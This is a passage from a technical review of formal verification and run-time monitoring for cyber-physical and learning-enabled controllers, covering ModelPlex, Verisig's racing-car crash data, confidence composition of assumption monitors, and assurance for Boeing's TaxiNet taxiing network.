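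The prediction monitor does not solve this problem, because it predicts only one cycle ahead and the brakes stay weak for the whole stop. Engineers must prove that the fallback is safe with weak brakes. They can do that by setting the braking deceleration in the model to 3 m/s², but the vehicle then needs 18.4 metres of clearance before it may accelerate, even on a dry road.

Practical evidence for the prediction monitor was also limited in 2016. Mitsch and Platzer derived one only for a water tank, where 31 of the 135 proof steps were manual. For the ground robot, they derived only a controller monitor. In a simulation of the tank, the controller monitor stopped an unsafe inflow, and the model monitor later detected an unexpected extra flow that the controller monitor could not detect. The extra flow was small enough for the fallback to prevent an overflow.

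### Proofs about robots among moving obstacles

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, applied the logic to robots that drive along circular arcs. They started from the dynamic window algorithm, a method from 1997 that considers only speeds and turning rates at which the robot can stop before the nearest obstacle. The original rule allows for the braking distance but neglects reaction time. For a robot with speed s, braking power b, maximum acceleration A and reaction time ε, the proof requires a distance greater than

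s²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εs).

With the numbers from the braking example, the first term is 10 metres and the second is the 1.4 metres that the original rule leaves out.

Moving obstacles make it harder to define safety, since a person can walk into a robot that is standing still. Mitsch and colleagues proved four versions of the safety property. The distances in the table use the braking example again, with obstacles moving at up to 2 m/s. For the third version, obstacles are also assumed to react within 0.5 seconds and brake at 2 m/s².

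| Version of safety | What the robot guarantees | Distance needed to accelerate | Prover steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | It never hits a stationary obstacle | 11.4 m | 30,355 | 89 s |
| Passive | It is never moving when a collision happens | 15.7 m | 51,956 | 268 s |
| Passive friendly | It also leaves obstacles room to stop | 17.7 m | 68,620 | 407 s |
| Passive orientation | It is responsible only for the area it can observe, and can stop within that area | 15.7 m from visible obstacles | 173,989 | 1,006 s |

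The prover did most of this work itself. For static safety, the researchers wrote 12 lines of guidance.

The monitor that Mitsch and colleagues derived from the passive version checks that no measured obstacle is faster than the assumed maximum. It then accepts only full braking, standing still, or accelerating with enough distance. A robot that never moved would pass all of these checks, so they also proved that a robot using their controllers can reach a waypoint, and that it can cross an intersection if the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed. The intersection proof took 234 lines of guidance because other traffic can block a robot in many ways.

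### Sensor error and false alarms

Real measurements never exactly match a model. If the model predicts 9.70 m/s and the sensor reads 9.71, an exact check fails although nothing is wrong. Mitsch and Platzer expected monitors for exact models to trigger the fallback rather often. They therefore include the expected errors in the model and prove safety again. The monitor then accepts a reading if some true value within the error range can explain it. Accepting these small deviations is safe because the new proof allows for them.

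Allowing for uncertainty and imperfect brakes increases the safety distance. In the robot proofs, an uncertainty of half a metre in position adds half a metre to the distance. An uncertainty of 0.5 m/s in speed raises the static distance in the example from 11.4 to 12.5 metres. Imperfect brakes reduce the braking power by a stated factor. A factor of 0.6 reduces it from 5 to 3 m/s², which gives the 18.4-metre distance for the wet road.

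Simplifications in the proof can also make a robot too cautious. To keep the arithmetic manageable, Mitsch and colleagues measure distance by the larger of the two coordinate differences. An obstacle 16 metres away diagonally counts as only 11.3 metres away, so the monitor blocks acceleration even though there is plenty of room.

A robot could still pass every check if its sensor errors fall outside the modelled range, for example if it fails to detect a glass door. With the theorem, less has to be proved about the robot's software, but the safety case also needs evidence that sensor errors stay within that range.

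Mitsch and Platzer note that frequent alarms point to an inadequate model that engineers should revise. A log of model-monitor alarms would also supply some of the data on failed assumptions that Littlewood and Strigini found missing. The log would omit failures that the sensors can't detect, so its count would be a lower limit.

### From a formula to running code

A monitor is only as reliable as the code that runs it. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) left open the translation of the monitor formula into machine code, which they considered conceptually straightforward but technically difficult in languages like C. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closed this gap with a chain of proofs from the model to the executable controller.

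The chain uses three theorem provers. KeYmaera X proves the model safe, Isabelle/HOL handles the step from exact real numbers to the interval arithmetic that a computer can carry out, and HOL4 supports the verified compilation into machine code. An error in KeYmaera X could undermine everything built on it, so the researchers also verified its reasoning in Isabelle/HOL. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes the result as a verified checker for proofs that KeYmaera X exports.

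Bohrer and colleagues ran the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware, which makes VeriPhy stronger evidence of practicality than the water tank simulation. With the software steps proved, safety depends on whether the physical surroundings match the model, which the monitors check during operation. The proof removes the difference between verified model and deployed program that was a problem for the neural network verifiers. It does not address the wet road example, in which the vehicle would crash even if the software worked perfectly.

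### Learning inside the verified limits

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it try actions and rewarding good results, but the trials can be dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) put ModelPlex monitors around the learner, an approach they call justified speculative control.

While the measurements fit the model, the learner may choose only actions that the verified controller allows. In the braking example, it could accelerate or brake at a gap of 12 metres, but only brake at 11. Fulton and Platzer prove that this restriction preserves the safety guarantee both during and after training. Nobody needs to verify the learned policy itself, because the guarantee comes from the set of allowed actions.

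If the model monitor's check fails, the learner stops pursuing its normal goal and tries to learn a way back to states that the model describes. No proof covers these speculative actions. The case for allowing them is that the verified fallback was proved safe only in a model that has just turned out to be wrong, so it may no longer be the best action. But learning takes trials, and a vehicle about to crash has time for very few. On the wet road, no action would be better than full braking.

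Fulton and Platzer tested several variants in a simple model of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. They report that the learner kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning. A simulation this simple is weak evidence of how well learned recovery would work on a real road.

Fulton (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a single accurate model is not enough for varied surroundings, and introduces ways to change a model while preserving its proof. For the braking vehicle, engineers could prove safety under one model for dry roads and another for wet ones. The vehicle would keep 18.4 metres away until a gentle brake test ruled out a wet road, and could then use the shorter distance. This handles the wet road better than speculative recovery does, provided that engineers thought of the right models in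 advance.

Newer work on run-time monitoring also uses probabilistic models, which assign a probability to each possible next state. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) and *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) both cite ModelPlex as earlier work. A ModelPlex monitor checks only whether each step is possible under the model, so it can't detect a run of readings that are each possible but together very unlikely. For example, brakes that always perform at the weakest level the model allows would pass every check, but a probabilistic monitor could flag the pattern as a sign of wear.

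## A model racing car: does a proof predict safe driving?

Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) provided some such data in *Case Study*, using a model racing car. They tried to prove that neural networks steer the car safely around a corner, then drove it around a real corner of the same dimensions and counted the crashes.

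The car comes from the F1/10 competition for small autonomous racing cars. In this study its only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along many laser rays. The network takes in these distances ten times a second and outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The throttle stays constant, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

### The track and the networks

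The modelled track is a square of hallways with right-angled turns. One set of equations predicts the car's position, speed and heading. Another predicts the LiDAR readings. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is

d / cos φ.

Rays that run almost parallel to a wall make this model hard to analyse. If the wall is 0.75 metres away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading of a ray that meets it head-on by about 0.1 millimetres. For a ray 80 degrees away from head-on, the same turn can change the reading from 4.32 to 4.79 metres.

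Ivanov and colleagues used two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, to train twelve networks. Each network uses 21 rays and has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. Both algorithms also train a second network, called a critic, to estimate future rewards, and TD3 uses two critics to make training more stable. The car earned points for every step without a crash and lost 100 for crashing. It also lost points for sharp steering outside the turns, because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

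### Computing where the car can go

The proof had to show that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds when it starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway. Seven seconds is long enough to take one turn and reach roughly the middle of the next hallway.

The verifier, Verisig, starts with the set of all permitted starting states and computes a set that contains every state the car could reach a moment later. It repeats this step to cover the full seven seconds. If no state in any of these sets is too close to a wall, the property holds.

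The computed sets can grow much larger than the true ones. Suppose a car is up to 10 centimetres to either side of the centre line, and its controller removes a fifth of that offset in each cycle. The true range shrinks from [−10, 10] to [−8, 8]. Interval arithmetic treats the offset and the correction of up to 2 centimetres as unrelated, so it gives [−12, 12]. After 70 cycles, or seven seconds, the computed range would extend about 35 kilometres to each side.

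Verisig therefore relies on a tool called Flow\*, which represents each quantity by a Taylor model: a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. The polynomial keeps the connection between offset and correction, so y − 0.2y becomes 0.8y. Flow\* was designed for hybrid systems, which switch between modes and follow differential equations within each mode. In *Verisig* (2018), Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues explain how to turn a network into such a system. The racing car's units compute tanh(x), a smooth S-shaped function of the weighted sum x. For a fixed x, the function g(t) = tanh(xt) satisfies

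g′ = x(1 − g²), with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = tanh(x).

Flow\* can follow this equation from t = 0 to t = 1 to get the unit's output, just as it follows the car's motion. Each layer of the network becomes one mode.

Verisig verified ten of the twelve networks: all six trained with TD3 and four of the six trained with DDPG. To limit the error, Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting range into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres wide. Each piece took an average of 1 to 6.5 hours, depending on the network.

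Adding more rays soon made the problem too large to verify. With 41 rays, Verisig handled only the smaller network, and even then the researchers stopped verification of 2 of the 100 pieces after 24 hours. With 61 rays, it handled neither network. A full scan from the car's LiDAR has 1,081 rays. Verification is difficult mainly because a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow each possibility separately. The network itself accounted for only 5% to 20% of the computing time.

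### The same corner in a real hallway

The real hallway contained surfaces that reflect laser light. When a ray bounces away from the sensor, the reading looks as if nothing is in that direction. Ivanov and colleagues first covered most of these surfaces and ran the car ten times with each of the twelve 21-ray networks, for seven seconds per run. They then repeated the runs in the unmodified hallway. The table shows the number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

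| Networks | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 6 trained with TD3, all verified | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| 4 trained with DDPG, verified | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| 2 trained with DDPG, not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified networks crashed in 10% of runs with the hallway's surfaces covered and in 36% of runs in the ordinary hallway. If the proofs are correct, every crash involved a violated assumption. In that case, 1 − P(A) in Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the probability that an assumption is violated during a seven-second run, was at least about 0.1 in the covered hallway and 0.36 in the ordinary one.

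Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the surfaces are covered. The results show that the model was fairly accurate in that setting. In a separate check with the car standing still, more than 90% of the rays that were not reflected came within 5 centimetres of the predicted distance. But the two unverified networks drove just as safely, so verification did not distinguish the safer controllers. If runs are independent, 10 crashes in 100 are consistent with a true crash rate of 5% to 18%, and 1 crash in 20 with a rate of 0.1% to 25%.

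A missing proof is also weak evidence of danger. In the 2019 preprint of *Case Study*, Verisig had verified only seven of the twelve networks. The published version reported proofs for three of the others, but 23 of the 24 driving results were the same in both versions.

In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm mattered more than the proof. TD3 networks completed 50 of 60 runs and DDPG networks 22 of 60. Networks that were easier to verify also tended to do better. Those that Verisig could verify in 0.5-centimetre pieces completed 52 of 70 runs, and those that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces completed 12 of 30. Ivanov and colleagues regard the need for smaller pieces as a sign that a network is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. But one DDPG network verified in the larger pieces completed only 2 of its 10 runs.

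The experiment covered at most 28 minutes of driving, with one car at low speed and only two unverified networks. That is enough to show that a verified network can still crash often, but too little to establish a low crash rate for any controller or to measure how much verification helps. Runs of the same network also tend to end the same way, so ten runs provide less information than ten independent trials.

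Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the effect of the reflections in simulation by removing five rays at random around the turn. Four of the networks then drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the real hallway, the same four had completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten runs. The safety proofs would therefore fail if the verification model included such faults, because these networks sometimes crash when rays are missing. The researchers tried to train a network that could cope with the faults but did not succeed. A follow-up paper, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), treats the reflected rays in real data from this car as adversarial noise, meaning errors that may take whatever values do the most harm.

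### Combining monitors into one confidence value

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, where the racing car study took place, proposed another way to monitor a proof's assumptions during operation. Unlike the yes-or-no monitors of ModelPlex, theirs output a confidence, which is an estimated probability that an assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine these values in three steps:

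1. Verify the system and write down the assumptions that are sufficient for safety, joined by "and" and "or".
2. Build a monitor for each assumption and adjust its output using recorded data.
3. Combine the outputs according to the formula from the first step.

For two assumptions that must both hold, the simplest rule is to multiply:

M = M₁ × M₂.

If one monitor gives 0.9 and the other 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.72. If only one of the assumptions has to hold, the rule becomes M₁ + M₂ − M₁M₂, which gives 0.98.

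A monitor is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies, so that the assumption holds on 80% of the occasions when the monitor gives 0.8. It is conservative if it never overstates the chance that the assumption holds. A conservative monitor may still raise many false alarms.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the error of the product for two assumptions. The proofs require that, once the combined value is known, learning whether one assumption holds says nothing about the other. They also require that each monitor's output already contains everything the combined value could reveal about its assumption. If the monitors' own calibration errors are at most e₁ and e₂, then whenever the product equals x, both assumptions hold with a probability of at least

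(x − e₁)(x − e₂),

provided that x is larger than both errors. With errors of 0.05, a combined confidence of 0.95 guarantees only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is a worst case. The average error has a separate limit, which also depends on how much the monitors' outputs vary. If both have a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is about 0.14.

These results concern the assumptions rather than safety itself. If the assumptions are sufficient for safety and the combined value is conservative about them, it is also conservative about safety, because the system is at least as safe as the assumptions guarantee. For the value to be well calibrated to safety, violating the assumptions must also usually lead to failure. Otherwise, the monitor will keep raising alarms when the system is in no danger.

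Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In both, one monitor estimates whether conditions are within the verified range, and the other checks whether recent measurements fit the model. In the first simulation, which was run 2,002 times, an underpowered car has to gather speed in a valley and reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. The verified range covers the car's starting position and the sensor noise, and the hill is sometimes steeper than the model assumes. In the second, which was run 194 times, an underwater vehicle has to follow a pipeline, staying between 10 and 50 metres from it. Here the verified range covers the vehicle's position and heading, and a fin gets stuck in a third of the runs on average.

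The table shows how well each value predicted safety. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Simulation and monitor | Average calibration error | Largest overestimate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill: starting conditions | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Hill: fit with the model | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
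| Hill: product | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Pipeline: position and heading | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Pipeline: fit with the model | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Pipeline: product | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The product did better than either monitor alone on the hill. For the pipeline, it improved only slightly on the better monitor, though it reduced the largest overestimate more substantially. Assumption violations were also good predictors of real failures. When an assumption was violated, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time.

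An overestimate of 0.18 is still far too large to support a safety claim of one failure in thousands of occasions. Squaring the product removed the overestimate for the underwater vehicle but raised the average error from 0.11 to 0.24. On the hill, squaring barely helped, because the overconfidence was in values above 0.9, where an operator would be most inclined to trust the system. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the confidence as an early warning and leaving the final decision about safety to something else.

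### Shared causes and missing assumptions

Multiplication treats the assumptions as independent. When all the assumptions must hold, a shared cause of failure makes the product too low, which is conservative, although Ruchkin and colleagues describe multiplication as conservative unless the assumptions share such a cause. For example, if two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9, the product is 0.81. If a shared cause makes them always fail together, both hold with probability 0.9, so the product is too low and the result is a false alarm. If they never fail together, both hold with probability 0.8, so the product is too high.

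The difference is small at high confidence. Designers who want to avoid assuming independence could use M₁ + M₂ − 1, which gives 0.8 here and is a safe lower limit if both monitors' values are right.

Shared causes of failure are dangerous when only one of several assumptions has to hold, as with redundant sensors. If two sensors each work with probability 0.9 and fail independently, at least one works with probability 0.99. If fog blinds both at once, the chance that both fail can be as high as 0.1, ten times the calculated 0.01. Butler and Finelli's warning about redundant software applies here too.

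The monitors can also share a cause of error. In the pipeline test, the position monitor uses the model of the vehicle's motion to update its estimate. When a fin sticks, that model is wrong, so the position estimate may be wrong too. An alarm from the second monitor is then a reason to distrust the position monitor, which conflicts with the requirement that each monitor already contain all the relevant information about its assumption. The product will still be low if the second monitor detects the stuck fin, but if it misses the fault, both values may be too high.

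No rule for combining the monitors' confidence values can account for an assumption that nobody listed. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues state in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that the combined confidence is a lower limit on the chance of success only if designers identify every assumption that might fail. On the racing car, monitors for the starting position and the steering response could both have given values near 1 while 36% of runs crashed.

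Even a complete list of assumptions can be combined wrongly. For an underwater vehicle that also avoids obstacles, Ruchkin and colleagues explain that missed obstacles matter when the detector reports none, and false detections matter when it reports one. Their printed formula swaps the assumptions about these two errors. A monitor built from it would ignore the possibility of a missed obstacle when the detector reports that there is none.

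A monitor that compares LiDAR readings with the known hallway would probably detect many reflections, since the sensor registers open space where there should be a wall. The warning would have to come quickly. The monitor in the hill simulation uses the last six readings, which would span half a second on the racing car, and at top speed the car travels 1.2 metres in that time. Neither simulation involved the racing car, so it is unknown whether the warning would have come in time.

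### Beyond 41 rays

Verification has become much faster since the racing car study. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues) reduced the growth of the error terms in the Taylor models and analysed the units of a layer in parallel. For a 21-ray network for this car and a 0.5-centimetre piece of the starting range, verification time fell from 52,021 to 3,411 seconds. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) extended the proof from one corner to any sequence of five kinds of track segment, by verifying the segments so that their proofs could be combined. That work used a simulated car.

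Another option is to compute the reachable states while the robot is driving. *Case Study: Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System* (2024) describes this for a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, which steers by LiDAR alone. The analysis can start from where the robot is now, so it does not have to cover every place the robot might start from. It still needs a correct account of what the sensor readings mean.

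Camera images remain much harder. An image of only 100 by 100 pixels gives the network 10,000 inputs, and no simple formula like d / cos φ predicts them from the car's position. According to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), few studies handle camera images directly. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that newer tools can analyse convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. But these tools still need a description of the images the camera might produce.

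Researchers therefore often replace the camera with a surrogate, a simpler model that produces an image from the vehicle's position. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes surrogates that are neural networks trained to generate images. The verifier can then follow the whole loop from position to image to steering command. The method limits the error by dividing the starting states where the controller's actions differ most. Researchers were still publishing work on such models in September 2026, including *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

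This kind of proof covers only the images that the surrogate can generate. If the surrogate never learned to generate glare on a wet floor, the proof does not cover glare, just as the racing car's proof did not cover reflective walls.

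## Aircraft taxiing by camera: proof around an unverifiable perception network

Researchers working on aircraft taxiing have found ways to avoid modelling camera images. They either guard the perception network with monitors that use other sensors, or replace the camera and network in the proof with assumptions about the network's outputs.

Much of this work concerns TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing. It uses a colour picture of the taxiway, 360 by 200 pixels, to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A conventional controller uses the two estimates to steer. In the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Corina Păsăreanu of NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University gives TaxiNet's average errors as about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees.

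### No definition of a taxiway image

A proof about TaxiNet would need a property such as "for every image taken 3 metres left of the line, the estimate is between 2 and 4 metres left". The condition on the estimate is easy to write as a formula, but the condition on the images is not. Each image consists of 216,000 numbers, and nobody can state which combinations of them show a taxiway from 3 metres left of the line, in any light, with any shadows and skid marks. TaxiNet has nothing like the lookup table that served as the collision avoidance networks' specification, or the formula for the racing car's laser readings. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath (2024), in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that perception networks typically learn from labelled data without any formal requirements. Engineers can still prove that tiny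 changes to one photograph barely change the estimate, but such a proof covers only near-copies of that photograph.

Under DO-178C, the usual certification standard for flight software, developers must show that software meets its requirements and does nothing else. They trace code to requirements and measure how much of it their tests exercise, because untested code might do something nobody asked for. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that neither method works for a neural network. Nothing in the network's code corresponds to a requirement, and a single image exercises almost all of the code, so coverage is uninformative.

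### Monitors that use other sensors

Cofer, an engineer at the aerospace company Collins, and his colleagues therefore built a run-time assurance system around the taxiing network, following ASTM International's standard F3269. According to NASA, the standard grew out of the agency's research on small drones, and ASTM published it in October 2017. The first version covered uncrewed aircraft, but the title of the 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, refers to aircraft systems in general.

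The standard applies the Simplex idea to aviation, using separately certified conventional software as the monitor. It treats every output of the complex function, here the network, as untrusted, even if the inputs are sound. Cofer says the long-term goal is to convince the US Federal Aviation Administration that such monitors are sufficient, so that developers can improve the complex function without recertifying the aircraft.

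The taxiing demonstration has three monitors that each estimate the distance from the centre line without the network:

- **The GPS monitor** adds up the velocity measured by satellite navigation. The system prefers this estimate.
- **The computer vision monitor** finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger error.
- **The inertial monitor** adds up measured accelerations, and takes over if both of the others are unavailable.

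A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data. The system uses it to decide whether to resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

A monitor selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if halted. The slow command avoids unnecessary stops on a runway, where a stationary aircraft is a hazard. Halving the speed also cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

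The formal proofs cover this decision logic. Cofer and colleagues automatically generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the code meets them. They also used the AGREE tool to check that the parts' guarantees fit together. The proofs don't cover the sensors, whose errors may not be independent. Lighting problems affect both the vision monitor and the network, and the system uses the vision monitor's estimate to reset the GPS position. The inertial monitor starts from the better of the vision and GPS estimates, so their errors can carry over, and it also drifts. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × 30² = 4.5 metres after 30 seconds.

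Cofer and colleagues tested the system with networks they had deliberately trained badly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports no failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the parts work together but not what share of failures the monitors would miss. He also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because GPS measures position without a camera and stopping is usually safe, but an aircraft about to land has no such easy fallback.

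### Replacing the camera with error rates

A safety case needs a figure for how often the network errs, although the architecture does not. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. The researchers divide the possible positions and headings into a few zones. For each true zone, they use labelled images to count how often the network reports each zone. The size of the table depends on the number of zones, not the size of the network.

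The table and the models of the controller and the aircraft's motion together form a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

A simplified aircraft with two safe states shows how this works. It is either centred or near the edge. When it is centred, the network misleads the controller in 5% of images, and the aircraft moves to the edge. At the edge, the network misleads the controller in 20% of images, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Otherwise it returns to the centre. Let cₙ and eₙ be the chances of leaving the taxiway within n steps from the centre and from the edge. Then

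cₙ = 0.95 cₙ₋₁ + 0.05 eₙ₋₁

eₙ = 0.2 + 0.8 cₙ₋₁,

and both chances are zero for n = 0. The chance from the centre is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% within two steps and about 8% within ten.

The real model has three zones for position and three for heading. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives probabilities based on 11,108 images from Boeing, and the table shows those for position. The centre zone extends 2.7 metres to either side of the line, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway at 8 metres.

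| True position | Network reports left | Network reports centre | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 31.9% | 68.1% | 0% |
| Centre | 0.2% | 96.2% | 3.6% |
| Right | 0% | 39.8% | 60.2% |

The network is accurate near the line but classifies most images from the left zone as "centre", even though correction matters more there. Its heading estimates are even less reliable. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network classifies its heading as left in 30.4% of images.

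With the published controller and motion model, these probabilities give a 7.7% chance that an aircraft starting on the line leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees within two steps. The chance rises to 27% within five steps and 49% within ten. Nearly all of the two-step risk comes from one sequence, in which the network wrongly reports that the aircraft points left and the controller turns it right, into the right-hand zone. The network then errs again, so the controller does not turn the aircraft back.

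The model is too coarse for these figures to be realistic crash rates. A single wrong turn shifts both the aircraft's position and its heading by a whole zone, while a real aircraft would receive many more images along the way. The calculation is more useful for showing which errors matter. An error made while the aircraft is on the line is harmless if the next estimate corrects it, so engineers gain most by improving the network's estimates when the aircraft is off the line.

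### Rejecting suspicious images

The researchers also tested a run-time guard, which they built with a tool called Prophecy. Prophecy looks for patterns in the values of the network's units that tend to accompany wrong estimates. The guard rejects any image that produces such a pattern, and after a set number of rejections the system aborts, for example by handing control to the pilot.

Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. The researchers then recalculated the error probabilities from these images alone and ran PRISM again. Păsăreanu reports that the guard made the modelled system safer.

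The drawback of this improvement is that the guard rejects almost one image in five. How often the system aborts depends on whether the rejections cluster. If they were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.179³, or about 0.6%. But consecutive images look alike, so a shadow that causes one rejection will probably cause several.

### Assuming that the network can give any answer

The error rates hold only for images like those in the test set, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also developed a worst-case analysis that uses no images. They first check that the controller keeps the aircraft safe if every estimate is correct, which exposes faults in the controller. They then assume the network can give any estimate at any time and work out which sequences of estimates could lead to an unsafe state.

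Removing those sequences leaves the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the network that still guarantees safety. In symbols, if M is the controller with the aircraft, N any perception system, P the safety property and A the weakest assumption, then

M combined with N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A.

Nobody can prove that TaxiNet satisfies A, but a monitor can check A during operation. If the next answer would violate A, the monitor stops the aircraft. The monitor uses only the network's answers, because the aircraft's true position may be unknown at that point.

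The monitor can detect wrong answers by looking only at those answers because the model specifies where the aircraft starts and exactly how it responds to each command. Each answer determines a command, so the monitor can track the aircraft's position. In the three-zone model, the monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead, but the network reports that it points left. The controller turns right, and the monitor now places the aircraft in the right-hand zone, pointing right. It then accepts only answers that make the controller turn left.

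With the monitor added, PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far. In this model, the monitor stops the aircraft exactly when it would otherwise enter an unsafe state. With the published probabilities, the chance of an unsafe state within five steps therefore falls from 27% to zero, but the chance of a stop is 27%. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that over long runs the chance of a stop approaches 100% for both networks, though much more slowly for the more accurate one.

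The method also works with finer zones. With 101 position zones and three headings, the monitor has 301 states and took 82 seconds to derive on a laptop.

The guarantee holds only if the model of the aircraft's motion is accurate. If a gust pushes the aircraft sideways or it slides on a wet surface, the monitor's calculated position is wrong, and the monitor may accept an answer that leads off the taxiway. Cofer's GPS monitor would detect the sideways movement because it measures motion instead of calculating it from commands, so the two kinds of monitor would work well together.

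Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive requirements for the network from the worst-case analysis. For example, when the aircraft is in the right-hand zone and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the network is allowed to report this correctly, to report the right-hand zone with a straight heading, or to report the centre with a right-pointing heading. All three answers make the controller turn left. If the network meets all such requirements, the modelled aircraft is safe. The requirements provide the condition on the estimate that a specification needs, and Boeing uses them to help define what the network must do. They do not define which images belong to which position, so engineers can test them only on labelled images.

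### What the image set leaves out

Gaps in the image set carry over to the probabilistic result. One gap is that some zones may have few images, which leaves their error rates uncertain. In the two-state example, suppose the 20% error rate at the edge comes from 8 errors in 40 images. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 9% to 36%, so the risk within two steps could be between 0.5% and 1.8%, even if the 5% rate for the centre is exact.

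The researchers account for this kind of uncertainty with a tool called FACT, which uses the counts behind the error table to compute a confidence interval for the probability that the whole system meets a safety property. More images make the interval narrower, but only if they represent the conditions in which the aircraft will taxi. Extra pictures taken at noon, for example, provide no evidence about dusk. When asked what happens if the image set is not representative, Păsăreanu answers that the analysis covers an average case, and that a system should be safe in at least that case.

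Average accuracy can hide a condition in which a perception network is dangerously inaccurate. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet put the heading in the right zone for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so they use a separate error table for each condition.

In the two-state example, the original error rates of 5% and 20% might apply in bright light, and rates of 30% and 50% in the dark. The chance of leaving the taxiway within two steps is then 1% in bright light and 15% in the dark. Pooling equal numbers of bright and dark images gives average error rates of 17.5% and 35%, and a calculated risk of 6%, far below the 15% risk for an aircraft taxiing at night.

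Watson and colleagues can also combine conditions by computing where the aircraft might be after a bright stretch and using the result as the starting point for a dark one. A further rule gives an upper limit on the risk for conditions in any order. But an expert still has to list the conditions and collect images for each, and the limit does not cover any condition missing from the list, such as snow.

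The Markov chain also draws the error at each step independently, although one long shadow might cause both of the errors needed to leave the taxiway. If every error at the centre had a cause that lasted into the next image, the risk of leaving the taxiway in two steps in bright light would be 5% instead of 1%. Engineers would need to measure errors on sequences of images and add persistent causes to the model, because collecting more single images does not solve this problem.

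### Searching for dangerous conditions

Two groups used simulators to look for conditions that a fixed image set might miss. At NASA Ames, He and Schumann studied a camera-based taxiing system with the same two outputs as TaxiNet (*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*). Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so one simulator can do only 480 a day. Their tool, SYSAI, therefore builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next run, favouring conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

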